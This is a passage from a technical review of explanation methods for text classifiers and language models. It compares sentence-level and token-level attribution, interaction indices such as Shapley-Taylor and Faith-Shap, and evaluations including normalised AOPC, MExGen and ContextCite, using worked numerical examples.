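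A balanced tree with d levels of splits has 2^d pieces at the bottom and needs on the order of 4^d runs, so the number of runs grows with the square of the number of pieces. A tree over 256 tokens would need about 65,000 runs. In practice, the software has a fixed limit on runs and always splits the piece with the highest total score next. If it reaches the limit, it divides the score of each unsplit piece equally among its members.

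As a result, equal scores within a phrase may only mean that the software never split the phrase. A sentence in which strong praise and strong criticism cancel out has a total score near 0, so the software may never split it either.

A binary tree can also change the sentence scores. Suppose three sentences share an interaction of 6. Their direct Shapley scores are 2 each. If the tree first separates the third sentence from the other two, the third gets 3 and the others get 1.5 each. Sentence totals from a tree-based explainer therefore equal direct Shapley scores only in special cases, such as a text of two sentences that the tree separates first.

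### Interactions that cover part of a group

In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) set out to explain why a group's score differs from the sum of its members' scores. They describe a model's output as a sum of AND and OR interactions. An AND interaction appears only when all of its words are present, like the meaning "heavy rain" in "raining cats and dogs". An OR interaction appears when any of its words is present, as when either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make a review negative. They prove that the Shapley value divides each OR interaction equally among its words, as it does each AND interaction.

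They then define a new score for a group S, which counts only the interactions that contain every member of S:

φ(S) = Σ (|S| / |T|) · I(T)

The sum runs over all sets T that contain all of S, and I(T) is the combined strength of the AND and OR interactions among the members of T. For sentence A in the running example, only the interaction among all three tokens qualifies. A has two of the three tokens, so its score is 4. The 2 that token 1 adds by itself doesn't count, because token 1 is only part of A.

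Zheng and colleagues prove that the gap between a group's summed Shapley score and this new score comes entirely from interactions that cover some but not all of the group. Here the gap is 6 − 4 = 2, which is token 1's separate effect.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't explain the mismatch that they start from. They define the mismatch as the difference between the summed score and the Shapley value of the group as a single feature, which is the direct score. In the running example that difference is 6 − 5 = 1, and it comes from the interaction that covers all of A. Two simpler functions separate the two gaps completely:

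| Function | Summed score of A | Direct Shapley score of A | New score of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6·x1·x2·x3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2·x1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

In the first function, no interaction covers only part of A. The theorem therefore predicts no conflict, but the summed and direct scores still differ. In the second function, the summed and direct scores agree, but the new score is 0.

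The new score also depends on how one separates AND from OR. The model from an earlier section outputs 1 if a review contains "superb", "excellent" or both. If it is described with a single OR interaction of 1, the pair scores 1. If it is described with AND interactions only, each word contributes 1 and their interaction contributes −1, so the pair scores −1. Both descriptions reproduce the model exactly. Zheng and colleagues look for the description with the smallest total strength, which here is the OR version. The summed and direct scores are 1 under either description.

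For whole sentences, the bigger problem is that a single irrelevant word sets the new score to 0. One of the axioms Zheng and colleagues give for the score is that a group scores 0 if any of its members never affects the output. If a word with no effect, such as "the", were added to sentence A, the sentence's new score would fall from 4 to 0, while its summed and direct scores would stay at 6 and 5. The new score measures whether a set of words works as a unit, which is useful for a two-word phrase, but it doesn't measure how much a sentence contributed.

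### Testing whether a phrase is a unit

Zheng and colleagues use this to test whether a model treats a group of words as a unit. Their measure, Q, is the proportion of the total strength of interactions involving the group that comes from interactions containing the whole group. Each interaction's absolute strength is weighted by the group's share of the words in it. For sentence A, Q is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. Two related measures do the same for a single member of the group.

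The first test used small networks trained to reproduce 20 functions made of known interactions, similar to the running example. The average Q was 0.95 for groups that only appeared whole in an interaction, 0.59 for groups that appeared sometimes whole and sometimes in part, and 0.01 for groups that only appeared in part. The two related measures ranked the three types in the same order. This is a good check that the calculation works when the answer is known, but the functions consist of exactly the kind of interaction Q is meant to detect, so the test doesn't show that language models are built from such units.

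For real text, they fine-tuned BERT-large and Meta's LLaMA to classify film reviews and hand-picked ten words in each sentence as the features. In one sentence, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.743 on BERT-large and 0.746 on LLaMA. The pair "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, had a Q of 0.425 on BERT-large.

The difference is in the expected direction, but these are two hand-picked phrases from two sentences. Without averages over many phrases, nobody can tell whether 0.425 is unusually low for a pair of words. Q also can't be used to compare units of different lengths, because a single word always has a Q of 1 and an interaction is less likely to contain every word in a larger group.

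### Scoring the interactions themselves

Giving a sentence a single score requires choosing whether and how to count its interactions with the rest of the input. An interaction index instead reports interactions separately, with one number for each token and one for each pair or larger combination of tokens, up to a chosen size.

The Shapley-Taylor index comes from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. When it stops at pairs, each token's score is the change in output when that token is added to an empty text. For each pair, the index calculates

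v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

where T is the set of tokens that arrive before both i and j, and averages this over all orders of arrival. The result is 0 if the two tokens never interact. An interaction among three or more tokens is divided equally among the pairs within it. In the running example, token 1 gets 2, tokens 2 and 3 get 0, and each of the three pairs gets 2.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) adds a score for each pair of tokens to KernelSHAP's regression and still requires the regression to match the model's score exactly on the empty and full texts. In both indices, all the terms add up to the full text's score minus the empty text's score.

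| Method | Tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Each pair | Sum of all terms | Squared error on partial texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 4, 2, 2 | – | 8 | 60 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Faith-Shap | 1, −1, −1 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

The last column is the sum of the squared prediction errors over the six subsets that contain one or two tokens. Faith-Shap has the lowest total because it minimises this error. But it gives tokens 2 and 3 negative scores to compensate for pair scores that are too high, even though neither token ever lowers the output. Shapley-Taylor is correct for each token by itself but overestimates every pair.

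Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor scores single features only by what they do alone. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the result, and each pair subtracts 0.2 because some pairs don't cooperate, so the full group produces 11 − 0.2·55 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair a score of 0, although smaller teams achieve a lot. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the example's actual values of 1 and −0.2. I find this objection convincing for questions about how a model behaves on partial inputs, but Shapley-Taylor more directly shows what a word does without context.

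An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, isn't complete. In the running example, it gives each pair a score of 3, so the pairs add up to 9 although the interaction is only 6. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the excess grows with the number of features involved. For a pure interaction among n features, the pair scores add up to n/2 times the true amount.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tried their index on a hundred test sentences with a network that classifies film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction that captures the negation accounts for 78% of the total change in the output. In a review that opens with "A crisp psychological drama", the word "A" has almost no effect by itself, but its interaction with "crisp" accounts for 48%. They think the network has learned that "crisp" counts for more at the start of a review. These are selected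 examples. The researchers also first used integrated gradients to pick a few influential words in each sentence, because the method can't examine every subset of a long one. It could therefore miss an interaction between words that integrated gradients ranks low.

### Gradient-based versions

In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) extend integrated gradients to pairs of features with Integrated Hessians, a method that applies integrated gradients twice. The first pass gives each feature a score, and the second divides that score among all the features. Because integrated gradients is complete, the terms for one feature add up to its score, and all the terms together add up to f(x) − f(x′).

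In the running example, the first pass gives token 1 a score of 2·x1 + 2·x1·x2·x3. The second pass divides this into 2.67 for token 1 itself and 0.67 for each of the other two tokens. Dividing the other tokens' scores the same way gives single-token terms of 2.67, 0.67 and 0.67, and a term of 1.33 for each pair. The single-token terms include part of the interaction, so a positive term for token 2 doesn't mean that token 2 has any effect alone.

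An advantage of Integrated Hessians over the indices based on Shapley values is that adding up the token terms gives the same result as treating each sentence as one feature. This is because the chain-rule argument from the previous section applies to both passes. Either way, sentence A gets 4.67, sentence B gets 0.67, and the interaction between them gets 2.67.

Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, score phrases along a parse tree, which divides a sentence into clauses, phrases and words. For each group in the tree, the method averages the derivative of the output in the direction of that group's change from the baseline. The absolute value of this average, divided by the total for all groups, is the group's "dividend". A phrase's score is its own dividend plus those of all the smaller groups inside it, down to single embedding dimensions.

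The score of the whole sentence is 1 whatever the model's output. Sikdar and colleagues acknowledge that the method satisfies completeness only trivially. The scores are proportions of a total that the method constructs, so they don't divide up a logit.

Sikdar and colleagues' formula for a group's dividend doesn't measure the interaction within the group, although they treat the dividend as that interaction's importance. The derivative in a group's direction is the sum of its members' integrated gradients divided by the length of the step from the baseline. For x1 + x2, this derivative is 1 for each feature and 2/√2, or 1.41, for the pair. Dividing by the total, 3.41, gives the pair a dividend of 0.41, even though the two features don't interact.

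With real embeddings, by contrast, the groups add almost nothing. In the paper's example, "Frenetic but not really funny", the words "Frenetic" and "but" score 0.269 and 0.137, and the phrase "Frenetic but" scores 0.407. That is 0.001 more than the sum, which could be rounding. The other phrases in the example are just as close to their sums. This is to be expected when each word contributes 768 dividends and the phrase only one. In practice, phrase scores are nearly the same as summed word scores, and opposing words don't cancel, just as they don't in summed gradient norms.

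Sikdar and colleagues trace the study of phrase interactions in text to contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced for LSTMs in 2018 and others later extended to more types of network. The method splits the logit into a part that comes from a chosen phrase alone and a part that involves the other words. These two parts add up to the logit, apart from a constant. The phrase-alone parts for several phrases generally don't add up to the logit, because an interaction between two phrases goes into the second part for both. In the running example, an exact version of the method would split the logit of 8 into 2 and 6 for sentence A, and into 0 and 8 for sentence B.

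### Should the mismatch be minimised or reported?

Zheng and colleagues argue that the mismatch between group and member scores is unavoidable, and that researchers should explain it instead of trying to remove it. They give Faith-Shap as an example of the approach they reject, and say it uses a squared error to push a group's value towards the sum of its members' scores.

This describes only the simplest version of Faith-Shap, which has no pair terms and returns ordinary Shapley values, so it has the mismatch. With pair terms, the regression compares the output for a group with the sum of its members' scores and the scores of the pairs inside it. Most of what the members' scores can't account for then appears in the pair scores, which makes most of the mismatch visible.

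Some methods avoid the mismatch between a sentence's score and the sum of its words' scores. The Banzhaf value avoids it when two features merge, but doesn't satisfy completeness. The Owen value avoids it for one chosen partition, but doesn't fully satisfy symmetry. Integrated gradients avoids it for every partition. Agreement between levels is convenient in a tool that lets users zoom in from sentences to words, but it doesn't make either set of scores more accurate.

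Reporting seems the better policy, but the difference between the summed and direct scores isn't the right number to report. In the running example it is only 1, although three quarters of the output depends on both sentences, and in 6·x1·x3 it is 0. It is more informative to treat the sentences as features and apply an interaction index to them. With two sentences, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both give

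- sentence A alone: 2
- sentence B alone: 0
- A and B together: 6

These numbers add up to 8 and correctly predict the output for every combination of sentences. They also show that B has no effect without A, which none of the single scores for B (3, 2 or 6) shows.

This becomes harder to read as texts get longer. For ten sentences, an index that stops at pairs reports 55 numbers, one for each sentence and one for each of the 45 pairs. A hundred sentences have 4,950 pairs. A tool would have to show only the largest numbers, and those would no longer add up to the total. Larger interactions also bring back the original problem, because an index that stops at pairs needs some rule to divide up an interaction that involves three sentences.

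### Choosing where a unit begins and ends

All of these methods except ordinary token scores need someone to choose the groups. Minimising the mismatch between summed and direct scores can't settle the choice, because the mismatch is zero for both the largest and the smallest possible groups. If the whole text is one group, its summed and direct Shapley scores are both 8, but that single score doesn't show which parts of the text mattered. If every token is its own group, the two scores are equal by definition.

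*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) groups features that interact in the model and keeps the others separate. In x1 + 2·x2·x3, with all three features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, Shapley values give each feature 1. Shapley Sets gives x1 a score of 1 and the pair x2, x3 a score of 2. Since features in different groups don't interact, a group's score is the same whether it is measured as the output with only that group present, the drop in output when the group is removed, the sum of its features' Shapley values, or the Shapley value of the group treated as one feature. The search for groups repeatedly halves the set of candidates, so it needs only about n·log n comparisons for n features.

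This is the cleanest solution when a model consists of separate parts. In the running example, however, all three tokens interact, so the method returns a single group with a score of 8. The same would probably happen with most texts, since attention lets every word influence how the model processes the others. The method ignores interactions below a threshold, which would keep some groups apart, but someone has to set that threshold. A high threshold produces small groups whose scores ignore real interactions, while a low one may produce groups too large to be useful.

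A related approach groups features according to the structure of the input. Rashid and colleagues replace the fixed rectangles of SHAP's Partition Explainer with regions of similar colour and coherent shape. They report that this locates objects with fewer runs of the model, and participants in a 20-person study preferred the resulting heatmaps. A parse tree could define the groups for text, but a model may rely on a combination of words that no parser would group together.

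Even with fixed groups, a high score is ambiguous. Naudot and colleagues point out that a group can score highly because its members have a strong joint effect or because it contains several features that matter individually. If sentence A contributes 3·x1 + 3·x2 in one model and 6·x1·x2 in another, its direct score is 6 in both. Deleting one of the words would halve the effect in the first model and remove it entirely in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires running the model on parts of the sentence, which scoring whole sentences was meant to avoid.

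## Do sentences make better units than tokens? The experiments

A better unit could be one whose scores stay the same when someone repeats the calculation or retrains the model (stability), one whose scores reflect what the model does (faithfulness), or one that helps people. Having one of these qualities doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a method that always highlights the opening sentence is perfectly stable, but its highlights contain no information about the model.

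Zafar and colleagues made the original comparison of sentences and tokens. They explained the predictions of classifiers for three kinds of text: film reviews (positive or negative), medical abstracts (five groups of conditions) and Wikipedia articles (promotional or neutral). The four models were BERT, its close relative RoBERTa, and a smaller version of each. Reviews average 10 sentences, abstracts 8 and articles 117. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at once, so the classifiers presumably processed only part of most articles.

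### Do the scores stay the same?

For each text, Zafar and colleagues took the top-scoring 25% of the units from two sets of scores. They divided the number of units in both top quarters by the number in at least one. This gives an overlap between 0 and 1, which they used in three checks:

- **Retraining:** compare two classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights. The overlap should be high.
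- **Scrambling:** compare the trained classifier with a copy whose final layers have random weights. The overlap should be low, because otherwise the scores hardly depend on what the classifier learned.
- **Repetition:** run SHAP ten times on the same classifier and text. The overlap should be high.

The table counts the models, out of four, on which sentences did better than tokens.

| Check | Sentence score | Reviews | Abstracts | Wikipedia |
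|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | direct SHAP | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Retraining | summed SHAP | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Retraining | summed integrated gradients | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Scrambling | direct SHAP | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Scrambling | summed SHAP | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Scrambling | summed integrated gradients | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Repetition | direct SHAP | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Repetition | summed SHAP | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences are more robust, which is mostly true for direct SHAP scores on short texts. But on Wikipedia articles, retraining changed direct sentence scores more than token scores for all four models, by 4 to 25 percentage points of overlap. Integrated gradients did worse with sentences in 10 of the 12 scrambling comparisons, possibly because summing tends to move long sentences towards the ends of a ranking, and sentence length doesn't depend on the classifier's weights.

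The clearest result in favour of sentences came from repeating direct SHAP, where they led tokens by 12 to 67 points. Most of this lead probably comes from having fewer features. For a ten-sentence review, the software sampled 2,068 subsets, about twice the number possible, so repeated runs used much the same ones. For a 200-token review, it would sample only 2,448, a tiny fraction of those possible. Cutting the review into ten arbitrary chunks would probably have stabilised the scores just as well. Sentence scores made by summing token scores don't have this advantage. With SHAP, they varied more than the token scores in 17 of 24 comparisons, including those from the same check on the scrambled classifiers.

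The overlap measure is also much coarser for sentences. For BERT on film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical after retraining in 53% of cases, while the top quarter of tokens never was. In a review with ten sentences and 200 tokens, the top quarter is two or three sentences or 50 tokens, and two classifiers will rarely agree on all 50 tokens. The 53% is still far above chance, since two pairs picked at random from ten sentences match in only 1 of 45 cases.

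Chance could explain much more of the scrambling result. The trained and scrambled BERT classifiers had no top sentences in common in 49% of reviews, but no top tokens in common in only 8%. A simple calculation shows what random rankings would do:

| Sentences in the text | Sentences in the top quarter | Chance of no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| 10 | 2 | 28 of 45 (62%) |
| 10 | 3 | 35 of 120 (29%) |

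Two random sets of 50 tokens out of 200, by contrast, almost always have some tokens in common. Sentences would therefore look better on this check even if the rankings were meaningless. Zafar and colleagues compare medians, and with two top sentences out of ten, meaningless rankings would put the median for sentences more than ten points ahead. With direct SHAP on reviews, sentences actually led by 11 to 17 points for three models, while tokens led by 14 points for RoBERTa.

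The scrambled classifier is an odd standard of comparison too. The BERT version labelled only 27% of reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Reversing its answers would make it right 73% of the time, so it could still tell positive reviews from negative ones. SHAP explained whichever label each classifier chose, so in most reviews the two top quarters were evidence for opposite labels, and there was little reason to expect them to overlap.

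### Do different methods agree on phrases?

If two attribution methods highlight different words in the same phrase, their disagreement may not matter much. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, tested how often this happens. They applied six methods to a classifier that predicts whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

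Some of the disagreement is of this kind. In two-word phrases such as "the ships", the plain gradient almost always selected the noun, whereas in 899 of those 1,951 cases, gradient × input selected the word before it, such as "the".

Kamp and colleagues then used a parser to group the tokens into short phrases, which reduced an average of 24 tokens to 15 phrases. They counted a phrase as selected if a method had selected at least one of its tokens. On a scale from 0.5 (no agreement) to 1, average agreement between methods rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases. Random selection gave 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, so the margin over chance seemed to grow from 0.07 to 0.12.

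However, this estimate of chance assumes that each method selects four tokens, and the methods often selected more. Kamp and colleagues also compared each method with a shuffled copy of its own scores, which accounts for the number of tokens it selects. Averaged over the six methods, agreement with the shuffled copies was 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. Agreement between the actual methods was only about 0.03 higher in both cases, so most of the improvement probably comes from larger units being easier to match by chance. The finding about nouns and determiners doesn't depend on this, and is a good reason not to read too much into which word of a phrase a method highlights.

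### Deleting words and deleting sentences

*On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that judges the sentiment of every natural text correctly but gives the opposite answer if there is no verb. If a method deletes "was" from "The food was nice", it measures a reaction that no ordinary review would trigger. Researchers call inputs like this verbless sentence out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike the data the model learned from.

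To measure the problem, Rychener and colleagues deleted either a random sentence or the same number of words chosen at random from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They then compared BERT's embeddings of the passages before and after the deletion using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other set. This distance was 8.6 after deleting words and 4.1 after deleting sentences.

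They also trained a program to recognise altered texts from their embeddings alone. It did much better when five words were missing than when a sentence was, even though sentences in these passages average 27 words. For most models, its accuracy on missing sentences was close to the 50% that guessing would give. The pattern was similar for Amazon reviews, Reddit comments and newspaper articles. RoBERTa was the exception, because the program could still often detect a missing sentence from its embeddings, though less often than missing words.

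This is good evidence that deleting sentences produces more natural inputs, but not that the classifier's predictions on those inputs are right, which an explanation requires.

The Wikipedia passages average 138 words but only 5.1 sentences, so deleting sentences also leaves far fewer subsets to search. Rychener and colleagues therefore proposed GUTEK, which deletes as few sentences at a time as possible and fits a linear model to the results. They compared it with LIME, summing LIME's word scores within each sentence. The task was to explain how a model decides whether a passage answers a question, and the correct explanation was the sentence containing the answer. The table shows the percentage overlap between the selected sentence and the correct one for two models.

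| Method | Altered texts | Classification model | Question-answering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| LIME, summed | 10 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME, summed | 100 | 58.0 | 69.9 |

LIME's poor result with ten altered texts is unsurprising, because it has to estimate well over a hundred word scores from ten outputs. The comparison is still fair for someone who pays for every run of a model. Rychener and colleagues report that GUTEK also did better than LIME with 1,000 altered texts on a random subset of the data. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of more natural texts from the benefit of estimating fewer scores. The benchmark also suits a method that scores sentences, because its correct answer is always a sentence. Rychener and colleagues suggest that words may be preferable for short texts such as tweets, and paragraphs for very long ones.

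### Why faithfulness scores are hard to compare

A common test of faithfulness deletes the highest-scoring units first and measures how much text must be removed before the prediction changes. By this measure, sentences do much worse than tokens. For BERT on film reviews, Zafar and colleagues had to delete 15% of the text when SHAP scored tokens and 61% when it scored sentences directly. Tokens also did better on every other combination of model and dataset.

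This doesn't show that the sentence scores are less faithful. Suppose a review has 200 tokens in ten equally long sentences, each with one word of praise, and the prediction changes once five of those words are gone. Even with perfect rankings, changing the prediction would require deleting only five tokens (2.5% of the text) when deleting by token, but five sentences (50%) when deleting by sentence. Zafar and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, because the important tokens in their example are spread throughout the review.

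Comparing two kinds of sentence score avoids this difficulty. Direct SHAP scores for sentences required less deletion than summed token scores in all 12 combinations, by 4 to 17 percentage points. This supports scoring sentences directly, although part of the gap may come from sampling errors in the token scores.

A similar problem affects comparisons between models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) examines the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is calculated by removing features one at a time in the order of their scores and averaging the drop in output over all the steps. If the highest-scoring features are removed first, a high AOPC is supposed to mean that the scores are faithful.

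Their first example has two linear models with four features, all equal to 1:

- f1 = 0.2·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.4·x4
- f2 = 0.1·x2 + 0.7·x3 + 0.2·x4

f1 and f2 both output 1, and the correct attributions are their coefficients. Removing the features of f1 in the right order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so the AOPC is 0.75. For f2 it is 0.9. Both attributions are perfect, but f2 scores higher because it relies mostly on one feature.

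Interactions between features also affect the best possible AOPC. In their example, it is 0.6 if the model needs only one feature of each pair, because the first removal from a pair then changes nothing, and 0.925 if the model needs both.

The same happens with trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a result of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models in this way. They propose rescaling the result:

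normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The limits come from the worst and best orders in which to remove features. Trying all N! orders of N features is feasible only for very short texts, so for longer ones Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which extends only the most promising partial orders at each step. Normalising often changed which model looked most faithful, but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model.

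Changing the unit also changes the limits, even when the model and text stay the same. In the running example, the best order gives an AOPC of 8 for both tokens and sentences. The worst order of tokens (3, 2, 1) lowers the output by 6, 6 and 8, an average of 6.67. The worst order of sentences (B, then A) lowers it by 6 and 8, an average of 7.

Normalising would put token and sentence scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but it can't show which unit is better, because a normalised score measures only how well a method orders the units it has. Two sentences have only two possible orders, so a random order gets a perfect score half the time. If the whole text is one unit, the upper and lower limits are equal and the formula divides by 0.

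Other researchers control for the amount of text removed. Boyle and colleagues plot the drop in output against the share of words removed instead of the share of groups. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, rank units by their score per token before removing them. These corrections stop a large unit from looking important just because it contains more text, but removing a large unit still removes the irrelevant words in it.

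Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases in 12 combinations of dataset, model and attribution method. They removed the same number of tokens for each kind of explanation. When they deleted the most important parts and checked whether the prediction changed, single tokens did best in seven cases and pairs of tokens in five. When they kept only the most important parts and checked whether the prediction stayed the same, pairs of phrases did best in seven.

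Sun and colleagues think phrases do badly at the first test because they contain words the model doesn't need, and do well at the second because they are more coherent. This seems plausible, though pairs of phrases differ from single tokens in more than size, because the pairs' scores measure interactions. Whatever the reason, the better unit depends on whether one deletes the highlighted text or keeps it.

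### Do sentence highlights help people?

Zafar and colleagues also paid crowd workers to label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Each worker labelled 50 texts with either no highlights, the top tokens highlighted, or the top sentences highlighted. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers highlighted at most 10% of each text and cut short any sentence that would have exceeded this limit.

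| Highlights | Accuracy, reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Minutes, reviews | Minutes, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% | 35 | 38 |
| Tokens | 80% | 61% | 35 | 52 |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 35 | 34 |

Sentences did better than tokens on both tasks, and the paper calls the benefit significant, but its statistics don't support this for accuracy. The p-values for the difference between sentences and tokens are 0.03 for reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia, both above the threshold of 0.017 that the researchers set to allow for multiple comparisons. The three conditions differed significantly for reviews (p = 0.001), but workers did best there with no highlights.

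The evidence is weaker still because the tests treat every answer as independent. In the comparison of tokens and sentences for reviews, only about 28 workers gave the 1,400 answers, and someone who is careless with one review will probably be careless with others. The largest effect was on Wikipedia articles, where sentences saved 18 minutes. But working times varied widely, and with 12 workers in one group and 15 in the other, a simple t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.07. This study therefore doesn't establish the advantage, though a larger one could well confirm it.

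The workers also had to give the correct label rather than predict the classifier's output. Zafar and colleagues considered the two tasks almost equivalent because the classifiers were over 90% accurate on both datasets. But a developer usually needs an explanation most when the model is wrong, and the experiment doesn't test whether the highlights help in those cases.

Sun and colleagues did test whether explanations help predict the model's answers, but they used a second language model instead of people. Pairs of phrases helped it most in 9 of 12 cases, by up to 7.9 points on a scale of 100. They also matched the words marked by human annotators more closely than single tokens did. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) similarly reports a correlation with one annotator's ratings of 0.31 for words and 0.66 for phrases, but describes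 the phrase results as difficult to interpret. An explanation can agree with annotators, and so look sensible, without being faithful to the model.

People don't clearly prefer sentence-level explanations when researchers ask them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed 88 machine learning practitioners explanations of news summaries, some with scores for whole sentences and some that divided the most important sentences into phrases. The practitioners chose the mixed version 56% of the time and the sentence version 44%, which is not a significant difference.

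Highlighting itself may be the problem. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, most participants judged highlighted words negatively. One participant asked for a short note next to the highlights explaining why they were relevant, which highlighting whole sentences would not have provided either.

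## Generated text: many output tokens and long contexts

A classifier gives one score per class, but a language model's answer can run to hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability. Attribution methods explain a single number, so explaining the whole answer requires choosing one number to represent it.

### One number for a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the prompt and on the response so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. For a response R with tokens y1 to yT,

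log p(R) = log p(y1) + log p(y2 | y1) + ... + log p(yT | y1, ..., yT−1)

where every term also depends on the prompt.

A method that satisfies linearity can therefore score the input separately for each response token and add the results. Take a context of two sentences and a response of two tokens. With the context, the tokens have log-probabilities of −1 and −0.5. Without it, they have −3 and −5. A complete method might give these scores:

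| | Token y1 | Token y2 | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Sentence B | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Each column adds up to the rise in one token's log-probability, and each row adds up to one sentence's score for the whole response. The grand total of 6.5 is the rise in the response's log-probability, from −8 to −1.5. A tool can explain one statement in a long response by adding up only the columns for that statement.

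The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a change in it isn't the sum of the per-token changes. If removing a sentence halves the probability of each of ten tokens, the response's log-probability falls by 0.69 per token, or 6.9 in total, and its probability falls to about a thousandth of its original value.

Toolkits differ in whether they sum over the response tokens for the user. Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2024) describe Captum as adding up the log-probabilities of the response tokens before scoring the input, and SHAP's Partition Explainer as returning a separate set of input scores for each response token. They summed the Partition Explainer's scores over the response to compare it with their own method, MExGen. This is valid because the scores are linear in the output being explained. Captum also lets users define the pieces of input to score, while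 the Partition Explainer groups the tokens automatically.

MExGen averages the log-probabilities of the response's tokens instead of adding them. This doesn't change the ranking of sentences for one response, but it changes comparisons between responses. Suppose removing a sentence lowers the total log-probability of a 5-token answer by 5 and that of a 100-token summary by 20. The sentence then scores higher for the summary if the log-probabilities are added, but higher for the answer if they are averaged (1 per token versus 0.2).

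### The explanation covers one fixed response

The log-probability of a response depends on its exact wording. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.6 and "It is Paris" with probability 0.3, and removing the instruction "Be brief" swaps the two probabilities. The log-probability of "Paris" falls by 0.69, so the instruction gets a substantial score, even though the model names Paris with probability 0.9 either way. The score is correct for the wording, but a user who asked why the model chose Paris would probably misread it.

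Completeness accounts for the rise in one response's log-probability, but not for which other responses lost probability. To explain why the model said Paris and not Lyon, a user can subtract the log-probability of a response that names Lyon from that of the Paris response and attribute the difference. If the attribution method is linear, the scores for this difference are the Paris response's scores minus the Lyon response's scores.

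Another option is to let the model write a new response to each altered prompt and measure how similar that response is to the original one. This tolerates paraphrase and works for models that return only text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several similarity measures, including BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the two texts' tokens. A complete method would then divide the loss of similarity among the input features, and the units of that loss would depend on the measure and on the additional model used to compute it.

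Scores based on log-probability held up best when the evaluation measure changed, and the paper recommends using log-probability where it is available. BERTScore came closest to log-probability. Participants in the user study nevertheless judged the BERTScore explanations more faithful. They could see only the text and the highlights, so their judgments show which explanations look convincing rather than which measure is more accurate.

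### ContextCite

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) ask which sentences in a supplied context caused a model to make a particular statement. A sentence can cause a statement without supporting it. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, the misread sentence caused the claim even though nothing in the context supports it.

ContextCite keeps each sentence with probability 1/2, runs the model on what remains, and records the probability p of the original statement. After at least 32 runs, it fits a linear formula to the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), and uses the formula's weights as direct sentence scores. The regression is a LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly 0. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 runs, but the penalty makes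 the problem manageable if only a few sentences matter. This was often true of the summaries and answers that Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined.

The weights need not add up to the change in the logit. In the running example, the outputs are 0 with neither sentence, 2 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 8 with both. Without the penalty, the best formula is −1.5 + 5·A + 3·B, which predicts 6.5 for the full context rather than 8. Its weights, 5 and 3, equal the direct Shapley scores only because there are two sentences. In general, a regression that counts every subset equally returns Banzhaf values, which don't satisfy completeness. The penalty also shrinks the weights, for example to 4 and 2.

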